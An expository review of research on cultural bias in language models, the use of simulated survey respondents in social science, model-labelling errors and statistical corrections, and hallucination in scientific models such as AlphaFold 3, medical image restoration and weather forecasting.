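Researchers who report a gain define a good answer in different ways. Zahraei and colleagues' main score rewards a model for matching a country's average. The score is simple to compute and allows comparisons between countries, but very few people may give an answer close to the average. Americans rate the importance of God at 6.7 on average, yet 39% choose 10 and many of the others choose 1. Google's Gemma 3 answered 7 in nearly every role. That was within 0.3 of the American average, but its error on the full spread of American answers was still 0.29.

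Representing the disagreement within a population is the better target for anyone who studies it, but it doesn't suit personal advice. Someone who asks whether to move back home to care for a parent doesn't want an opinion drawn at random from their compatriots. They may also disagree with most of their compatriots, and a model that gives them the majority view because of their nationality is stereotyping them.

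A model could label each answer with the perspective it represents, as OpinionGPT does by letting users pick one. This avoids presenting any answer as neutral, and a scientist can report the choice in a paper. But users have to know which perspectives to ask for, and a labelled perspective can still be inaccurate.

The disagreement is sharpest where local opinion conflicts with other people's rights. A historian who asks how many people in a country tolerate domestic violence needs the true figure, but few people would want an assistant to advise a user to tolerate it because a survey found that many do. Zahraei and colleagues take no position on which values a model should express, but they point out that developers already decide this when they train a model to refuse, usually without asking the people concerned.

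Scientists can avoid part of the dispute by asking a model to describe a group's opinions instead of giving an opinion. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which models matched real surveys more closely when they estimated the percentage of people who would choose each answer than when they answered repeatedly in a role. Some models could describe a group's disagreements accurately but failed to reproduce them when they answered as its members.

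## Language models as stand-ins for people in social research

Some social scientists have a language model answer a survey as hundreds or thousands of different people, then analyse the replies as if people had given them. Researchers call this silicon sampling, and its main attraction is its low cost. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, counts several startups and hundreds of papers devoted to it, and admits to being confused about why anyone thinks it is a good idea.

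### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence for the method comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and measure the difference between the groups' average answers, called the treatment effect. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Nature, 2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 the same messages and questions along with descriptions of hypothetical Americans, then calculated the effects from its answers.

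The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. It also did well on studies that nobody had published or posted when its training data ended, so it wasn't simply remembering results. In a second collection, of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

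A correlation doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. If every predicted effect were double the real one, the correlation would still be 1. GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as the real effects, according to Steve Bickley, an economist in Brisbane who wrote about the study. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned an experiment around a doubled effect would recruit a quarter of the people needed.

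Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, extended the method to groups that discuss a foreign-policy decision before making it. Each member was a copy of GPT-4o with its own persona. The simulated effects were in the same direction as those from real groups in five of six comparisons, but random guessing would match at least five about 11% of the time.

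The researchers also tested whether a person's traits, such as ideology or personality, changed the size of an effect. The simulated and human results agreed in 91 of 108 tests, all of them cases where neither showed a significant difference. In the other 17 tests, six differences appeared only in the human results and eleven only in the simulated ones. Even *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which argues for the technique, acknowledges low correlations for differences between demographic groups and for experiments outside surveys.

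### Too Western and too much alike

Cultural bias directly affects language models when they are used to measure opinion, rather than to predict how a message changes it. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 31B to answer the World Values Survey as a typical human being. Its answers placed it among the Catholic European countries on the cultural map. Naming a country in the prompt moved the model toward that country's real position, but not far enough.

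Simulated answers also vary too little. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT rate 11 social and political groups while answering as different Americans. Its average ratings were close to those in a major election survey, but its individual ratings varied less than people's, and the researchers judged the simulated answers unreliable for statistical inference.

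When simulated answers vary too little, weak evidence looks strong. Suppose a message raises the average answer on a ten-point scale by 0.3, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 3. With 500 people in each group, the difference is only 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 1, the same difference is almost five times its standard error and looks very unlikely to be due to chance.

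Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue that models also flatten demographic groups, making their members seem more alike than they are. Training favours the most probable answer, so less common views within a group disappear. Much of the text about a group also comes from outsiders, so a model told to answer as a deaf person may repeat what hearing people imagine deafness is like.

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center published a test of simulated polls, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026). The polls estimated American opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously. If 30% of a group disagreed with a statement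 but only 5% of its simulated members did, the simulation would miss five in six of the dissenters.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports the opposite distortion. Its simulation pulled every party's supporters toward an even split, with errors of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, compared with 6.6 for the whole sample. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. But the two reports suggest that the direction of the error depends on the system, and if it does, researchers can't correct for it without surveying some real people.

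Verasight's simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, a question pollsters ask often, but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, so nearly all of the error was systematic bias.

Repeating a simulation doesn't expose its bias. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Jahn and colleagues ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves and generated 21 simulated versions of the data. The simulations became good at reproducing their own earlier results but not equally good at matching people's responses.

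Some researchers try to solve the problem by giving the model more detail about each person. A digital twin is a model that receives a real person's interview or past survey answers and predicts how that person would answer new questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a project whose twins predicted 72% of new answers correctly. The twins were 88% as accurate as the people themselves, who didn't always repeat their answers when asked twice. Yet the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects the project tested. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a newer study in which twins still failed to replicate the views of the people they represented.

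### Realistic answers with the wrong effect

The twins' record is mixed because a model can come close to people's average answers and still miss the effect of a message. Suppose average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 without the message and 62 with it. A model that answers 61 in both cases is off by only one point each time but predicts no effect.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries that tested 11 ways of changing beliefs about climate change, support for climate policy and environmental action. They compared three small language models with two regression methods fitted to human answers. The models' errors on individual answers were only 7% larger than the regressions', but their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large, at roughly 9 percentage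 points.

Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made estimates of treatment effects less accurate. Adding examples from similar respondents to the prompt improved the accuracy of individual answers but increased the error on treatment effects in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error for environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The models also overstated the link between belief and action, with a correlation of 0.39 among simulated people and 0.11 among real ones.

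These were cheap models, and none was recent, so the sizes of the errors may not apply to the best current ones. But the warning about validation applies to any model. Even when simulated answers look realistic, researchers have to compare the simulated effects with real ones before trusting them.

### Personas built from values

Abels and colleagues tried to correct both the average and the spread by using personas that state a person's values directly. A typical persona lists the person's age, sex, education and country, and the model has to infer the values from these.

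The researchers start with the ten survey questions behind the cultural map. For each possible answer, a language model writes one sentence beginning with "You" that describes someone who would give it. The model is instructed to use wording that limits other inferences, so that a sentence about opposing homosexuality, for example, doesn't make the persona conservative on everything. To simulate Moldova, the researchers draw real Moldovan respondents from the World Values Survey and replace each person's ten answers with the matching sentences. The model then gives a probability for every possible answer to a new question, and software averages these probabilities across the personas.

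The researchers tested 12 models on ten countries, nine from the edges of the cultural map plus the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, the personas predicted the country's average answers better than country prompting or demographic personas did. The gains were largest for countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana, and this substantially narrowed the gap between those countries and the United Kingdom. Personas without the limiting instruction did worse, which suggests that models stereotype people from a single opinion. Relatively few personas gave most of the benefit.

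The answers were more varied than with country prompting but still much less varied than people's. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely answers more probable. On a scale with ends, this also pulls the average toward the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore add a second factor. If the model gives answer r a probability p, the new probability is proportional to

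p^(1/T) × e^(βr)

where T is the temperature and software chooses β so that the average doesn't change. Here is an invented example on a four-point scale, with T = 2:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 1% | 9% | 81% | 9% | 2.98 |
| Temperature only | 6% | 19% | 56% | 19% | 2.88 |
| With the second factor | 4% | 16% | 57% | 23% | 2.98 |

The researchers picked T for each question using human answers to the other questions. After this calibration, the spread of answers came much closer to that of real populations. But the correction adds variety without adding information about who disagrees, so it can't help a sociologist find out whether the dissenters are young or old.

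The method also needs a good existing survey of the population. It can estimate answers to questions that a survey of Ghana left out, but it can't simulate a population that nobody has surveyed. Abels and colleagues tested it only on the World Values Survey, and they note that models may recover associations more easily in a framework this well studied than in less documented areas. They also say that accurate averages don't imply accurate predictions for individuals.

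### Labels that change a conclusion

Cultural bias can similarly distort results when people wrote the data and a model only labels it. Suppose 10% of posts are hostile in both an American and a Nigerian sample of the same size. A model flags all the hostile posts, but also 5% of the harmless American posts and 15% of the harmless Nigerian ones. Its overall accuracy is 91%, yet its labels put the hostility rate at 14.5% in the American sample and 23.5% in the Nigerian one, when the true rates are equal.

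Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often language models' labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference where the human labels didn't, failed to produce one where the human labels did, or produced one in the opposite direction.

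The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. Picking conclusions at random would be wrong about 62% of the time by the same measure. The risk was about 5% for detecting humour but, with some models, over 65% for classifying ideology. It approached 70% for results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models included GPT-4o but nothing newer than mid-2025, so current models probably do better. But the researchers had removed texts on which human labellers disagreed, and these are probably harder for models too.

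A dishonest researcher could easily get a desired result by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where a real difference existed, at least one combination reversed it in 68.3% of cases. Better prompts did little on average to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion, since the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in that risk. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their model and prompt before they see any results, and report every combination they try.

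With only 100 human labels and no model, about 10% of the tests found a difference that didn't exist, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. But a sample of 100 misses many real differences, and even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong overall. Statistical corrections lowered false discoveries to the expected rate but raised the share of missed differences by as much as 60 percentage points.

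### Correcting a model with a small human sample

These corrections use the same principle as prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. A researcher collects many model answers, asks a smaller number of people the same question, and uses their answers to measure the model's error.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a population supports a policy. The model answers for 10,000 people, and 62% of its answers are in favour. The researcher also surveys 500 other people from the same population. For these 500, the model's answers average 0.60, but only half of the people are in favour. The model is therefore 0.10 too high, and the corrected estimate is

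0.62 + (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.52

The correction removes the model's bias even when the bias is large. Its precision depends on how well 500 people can measure the gap between the model and the population:

variance = (variance of the model's answers) / 10,000 + (variance of the gap between person and model) / 500

If the model matches 80% of the 500 people, the 95% margin of error is 3.9 percentage points. The survey alone would have given 0.50 with a margin of 4.4 points, so the model helps a little. Using a million model answers instead of 10,000 would reduce the margin only to 3.8 points, while surveying 1,000 people would reduce it to 2.9. If the model matched only half of the people, as it would if its answers were unrelated to theirs, the margin would be 6.2 points, and the researcher would do better to ignore the model.

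To guard against this, researchers can give the model's answers a weight λ between 0 and 1. The estimate becomes 0.50 + λ(0.62 − 0.60), which is 0.52 when λ is 1 and 0.50, the survey result alone, when λ is 0. In Zhu and colleagues' data on individual treatment effects, the best weights were typically 0.11 to 0.12. With a quarter of the human results available, adding the model's answers with a weight chosen from the data barely reduced the average error, from 0.086 to 0.085. Giving them full weight raised it to 0.100.

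The 500 people must come from the population under study, because the model's error differs between populations. Suppose a researcher studying Indonesian farmers surveys American students instead. The model's estimate might be 0.10 too high for the students but 0.15 too low for the farmers. The correction would then lower the estimate from 0.62 to 0.52, further from the farmers' true value of 0.77.

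Zhu and colleagues tested milder cases by drawing human samples that contained too many people of one kind. Using the model's answers reduced the error in 40.7% of 120,000 draws but raised the average error. Zaghouani points out that for labelling in several languages, the correction needs expert human labels in each language, but researchers often turn to models because they can't get those labels.

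Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, regard simulated people as unreliable substitutes for real ones but useful extra measurements. They provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between interviews and model answers. If an interview costs $5 and a model answer costs one cent, the 10,000 model answers in the example cost as much as 20 interviews. Interviewing 20 more people would reduce the survey's margin of error from 4.4 to 4.3 points, while adding answers from a model that matches 80% of people would reduce it to 3.9. The model answers are the better purchase in this case, but only because 500 people have already answered the survey.

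### Pilots and substitutes

The best-supported use of simulated participants is choosing what to test. A researcher who can afford to test only three of twenty messages can rank them all by simulation, then test the top three on people. Errors in the predicted size of an effect matter less here, because the experiment measures the actual size. According to Bickley, Ashokkumar and colleagues also found that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

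Researchers can use simulations in the same way to generate hypotheses, or to find confusing questions before a survey begins. A false lead then results in one failed experiment. Wrongly ranking a good idea last is worse, because nobody tests the idea or learns of the mistake. If a model leans toward WEIRD answers, the discarded ideas may be ones that would have worked elsewhere, so a researcher working in Ghana should probably include some low-ranked messages in the experiment.

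The evidence doesn't support publishing simulated answers as measurements of what a population thinks, how much its members disagree, how subgroups differ, or how large a treatment effect is. Recht distinguishes measuring from forecasting. Nobody has to interview voters to forecast an election, and the forecast can be checked against the result. In November 2026, simulated polls missed the margins in 14 Senate races by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* A simulated survey about family duties can't be checked this way, because there is no later count to compare it with.

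Proponents reply that the models should be compared with what researchers would otherwise use, which is often their own guess, and that GPT-4 matched pooled forecasts. This is a good argument for using the models in pilot studies, but a survey's readers expect to learn what people said. Proponents also expect the models to improve. Jacy Reese Anthis told Stanford's news service (2025) that another year of work could bring substantial gains, and that social science needs tools fast enough to keep up with society.

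Fine-tuning has brought some progress. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies that the strongest model hadn't seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than before fine-tuning. But models trained this way learn from the people social scientists have already studied. If most of those people come from WEIRD populations, as participants in psychology studies usually have, the predictions will improve most for the populations that researchers least need a substitute for.

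## Do models trained on other kinds of data avoid these problems?

A language model fine-tuned on the results of experiments keeps most of what it learned from text. A more drastic remedy is to train scientific models only on measurements, molecular structures or simulations. These models also help to test whether language causes hallucination and bias, because if it does, a model trained without text should have neither fault.

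### Learning from measurements

*Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science* (2025) describes the goal as a reusable model that learns directly from simulations, experiments and observations, then handles many kinds of scientific problem without retraining from scratch. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) argues that such models could replace slow simulations and help where data are few and noisy, as with defects in 3D-printed parts. These models are appealing because a telescope's readings, though they can be wrong, contain no jokes, fiction or popular myths, and a scientist can compare a model's output with new readings.

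*A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* (2026) describes one network for problems of fluid flow, radiation and mechanical structure. Its developers extended it to a new reactor component by training only 2.1% of its parameters, and its existing predictions didn't change. They also point out that engineering data come in many formats, which someone has to convert before training, a difficulty that language models largely avoid. For one rival model, a coordinate convention in this step changed the reported error more than tenfold. Developers' choices about preparing data therefore matter outside language too, as the choice of tokeniser does for Nepali.

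### Structure where there is none

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Most stretches of protein fold into a stable shape, but some, called intrinsically disordered regions, keep changing shape, so the correct prediction for them is no fixed structure. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that also covers DNA, drugs and other molecules. Its developers, at Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, acknowledged that this version can produce plausible but false structure in disordered regions.

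AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model. During training, software adds random noise to the positions of atoms in known structures and adjusts the network to recover the true positions. To make a prediction, the network starts from random positions and removes noise step by step. The predicted structure has sharp local detail even where the network has little basis for placing the atoms. AlphaFold 3 positions all the atoms together, so LeCun's argument about errors multiplying from token to token can't explain its mistakes in those regions.

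A gap in the training data probably contributes to the invented structure. Experiments often can't locate the atoms in a disordered region, so the known structures contain few examples of disorder. Text has a similar gap, because people seldom write that they don't know someone's birthday. Abramson and colleagues supplemented the training data with structures predicted by an older program, AlphaFold-Multimer, in which disordered regions appear as long, loose loops. This greatly reduced the invented structure but didn't eliminate it. AlphaFold 3 also gives each atom a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, and invented regions usually score very low. Biologists can treat a low score like "I don't know" and avoid relying on that part of the prediction.

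Estimates of how often AlphaFold 3 still hallucinates depend on what researchers count. The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) training page *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* calls these hallucinations "quite rare", but Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, report them at 22% of positions in 72 mostly disordered proteins.

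The 22% is probably too high as a measure of invented structure. Gopalan and Narayanan treated a confidence score above 70 as a prediction of order and a lower score as a prediction of disorder, so their figure includes positions where a database implied order and AlphaFold 3 was merely unsure. For 45 of the proteins, the database also didn't record whether disordered regions fold under some conditions, so some of the structure they counted as invented may be real.

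A blind test provides better evidence. In *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3*, Mehdiabadi, Del Conte and colleagues (2025) ran 68 programs on proteins whose disordered regions were not yet public. One way to detect disorder is to measure how exposed each position is in the predicted structure. By this measure, a randomly chosen disordered position ranked above a randomly chosen ordered one 94.7% of the time with AlphaFold 3 and 95.0% with AlphaFold 2, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence scores were worse at detecting disorder. AlphaFold 3 often gave higher confidence scores than AlphaFold 2 in regions where AlphaFold 2's scores were low, so its scores seem slightly less useful as warnings.

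AlphaFold 2 also predicts false structures, even though it isn't a generative model. *Fold or flop* examined 273 proteins with disorder confirmed by experiment. In some groups, AlphaFold 2 predicted a structure, usually a long helix, for up to 80% of the disordered positions. *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures* found that, for proteins made of repeated sequences, AlphaFold 3 predicted more of these unrealistic β-solenoids than AlphaFold 2 did, but with lower confidence. AlphaFold 3's diffusion method may make false structures more likely, but it can't be the only cause, because AlphaFold 2 doesn't use it.

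Repeating a prediction doesn't reliably expose errors. *AlphaFold3 and Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) found that AlphaFold 3's confidence scores were a good guide to disorder in single proteins. But when several proteins bind together, the model tended to produce the same structure on every run, whether it was right or wrong. Semantic entropy, which compares a language model's repeated answers to the same question, can also miss errors that the model makes consistently.

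Confidence scores also become less trustworthy when a protein differs from natural ones. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced amino acids in 200 proteins with ones chosen to disrupt the fold. With 40% of the chain replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins on average. With 20% replaced, its average confidence was 0.62 on a different scale, where scores above 0.6 usually count as high. They suspect that the network relies on memorised structures instead of the physics of folding. They didn't make the altered proteins in a laboratory, so some of the predictions could be correct, but changes this severe should have destroyed many of the folds.

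### Anatomy that is not there

Models that restore medical images also hallucinate, and their errors could harm patients. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration reduced the resolution of CT scans by a factor of four and trained a network to restore it. One restored image showed two loops of bowel where the original had one, and a structure resembling plaque that was not in the original. Doctors can usually recognise the streaks that a metal implant causes, but these false features looked like anatomy and were obvious only beside the original scan.

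To find such errors automatically, Kc and colleagues compared small patches of the restored and original images at different levels of detail. Their software flagged a patch if the two stopped matching at too coarse a level. They set the limit using hallucinations that they had marked by hand. These are the shares of about 12,000 patches that the software flagged, all from one patient's scans:

| Network | Smooth images | Sharp images |
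|---|---|---|
| Trained on smooth images | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Trained on sharp images | 4.2% | 7.5% |

Kc and colleagues attribute the first network's higher rate on sharp images to its training on smooth ones. But the second network, which had trained on sharp images, also did worse on them, so sharp images may be harder to restore or easier to flag. The software also found invented detail in images from a conventional method that uses no neural network.

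*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) explains why changing the method doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a scanner records only the average brightness of two neighbouring points, and the average is 50. The true values could be 50 and 50, or 80 and 20 if the edge of an organ runs between them. The first point's value differs by 30 between these cases, so any single estimate of it must be wrong by at least 15 in one of them. More training data would show how common such edges are, but not whether one runs between these two points in this patient.

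Iagaru and colleagues prove that if a method produces realistic images that fit the measurements, any false details it adds would barely change those measurements. They can also calculate a limit on the size of these details from a description of the scanner and the set of possible images. Some errors below that size are unavoidable for any method that produces nearly the same image each time.

They also quote a clinical study of faster MRI scans reconstructed by an AI system. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the sequences had new artefacts. Not every artefact looks like anatomy, but a few resembled disease, which doctors ruled out using other images from the same examination. Reconstruction can also remove real features. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces an example in which evidence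 of torn knee cartilage disappeared.

### Whose DNA

Uneven sampling can bias even a simple sum. A polygenic index predicts a trait, such as height or the likelihood of taking up smoking, from a person's DNA:

index = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is the number of copies of a genetic variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each β is the variant's effect, estimated from large studies whose participants mostly have European ancestry. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* reports that, for taking up smoking, the European samples were about 22 times as large as the African ones and nine times as large as the East Asian or Latin American ones. Europeans therefore made up about 79% of the four groups combined, and Africans less than 4%.

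*Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* tested indexes for 52 traits that researchers had built from European samples. The table gives their predictive power relative to Europeans, and how much of the loss comes from differences in which variants are common and which ones people inherit together:

| Ancestry | Predictive power | Loss due to these differences |
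|---|---|---|
| African | 24% | 82% |
| East Asian | 37% | 34% |
| South Asian | 51% | 25% |

Inheritance patterns matter because a variant in an index often has no effect of its own, but people tend to inherit it along with a nearby variant that does. Suppose the correlation between this marker and the causal variant is 0.9 in Europeans and 0.4 in another population. The marker then captures 81% (0.9²) of the variation in the causal variant among Europeans, but only 16% (0.4²) in the other population. The index would be much less useful there even if the causal variant had the same effect in both populations.

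Genetic effects seem similar in people of African and European ancestry. *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* compared British participants from both groups and estimated a correlation of 0.98 between effects for 47 of 53 traits. This suggests that for most traits, the main problem is who took part in the studies, and larger African samples could help correct it.

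Ancestry isn't the only thing that matters, though. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability*, found that a person's genetic distance from the study sample was a poor guide to how accurate the prediction would be, and that socioeconomic measures explained the variation in accuracy about as well. A study might therefore recruit people of every ancestry and still produce inaccurate predictions for poor people if most of its participants were well off.

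### What these models gain and lose

Scientists can check a predicted structure or a restored scan against a measurement, and they can build some of what they already know into the software. For example, two atoms can't occupy the same place, so AlphaFold 3 gives lower scores to candidate structures in which atoms overlap. Such rules don't catch every error. Some molecules have a mirror-image form that can act differently in the body, and in one test AlphaFold 3 predicted the wrong form in 4.4% of cases, even though its input specified the right one.

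Weather models offer another safeguard because a forecast can combine many outputs. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2025) discusses SEEDS, a diffusion model that generates hundreds of possible weather maps from a few conventional forecasts. A map could combine a temperature and a pressure that are each plausible but physically impossible together. SEEDS's developers checked for some inconsistencies and acknowledged that they couldn't rule out hallucinations in individual maps. But a forecast typically uses 512 maps, so one bad map changes the estimated chance of rain by at most 0.2 percentage points. An error shared by 100 maps could change it by almost 20 points, so the developers also compared the forecasts with past weather.

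Rathkopf concludes that scientists can rely on a model that hallucinates if the procedure for using it catches or limits the errors. Such a procedure requires mature knowledge of the subject, so it protects scientists least where they most hope to discover something. Kc and colleagues' method has a similar limit. It needs a full-quality scan for comparison, and hospitals usually want the network because they don't have that scan.

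Models with these safeguards can do a narrower range of tasks than language models can. AlphaFold 3 can't find a paper that already reports a protein's structure, explain why two laboratories disagree about it, or help write a grant application. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* suggests that scientific models could support AI agents, which might be able to do some of these tasks. However, a language model that describes AlphaFold 3's output could leave out the low confidence scores, so the scientist would again have to check what it wrote.

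### What language adds

Protein and imaging models also fill gaps with plausible detail, so the problem doesn't depend on language. This fits the proofs about computable systems in general, and the singleton bound, which depends on how thinly the training data cover the facts. Language models have the added problem that they can copy falsehoods from their training text, such as the myth about the brain, and human raters may reward them for sounding sure. Their errors are harder to check too, since no instrument can measure whether a paragraph sums up forty papers fairly, while an experiment can often establish where an atom is.

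Uneven sampling alone makes predictions worse for people left out of the data, whether the data are genomes or web pages. It probably explains much of why language models are less accurate about Laos than about France. Better sampling would help in both cases, because questions about a person's height or the population of a Laotian town have correct answers. Even a balanced sample would not settle how a model should answer questions about divorce. That part of cultural bias comes from learning what people value, which a model can't learn from data on proteins or weather alone.
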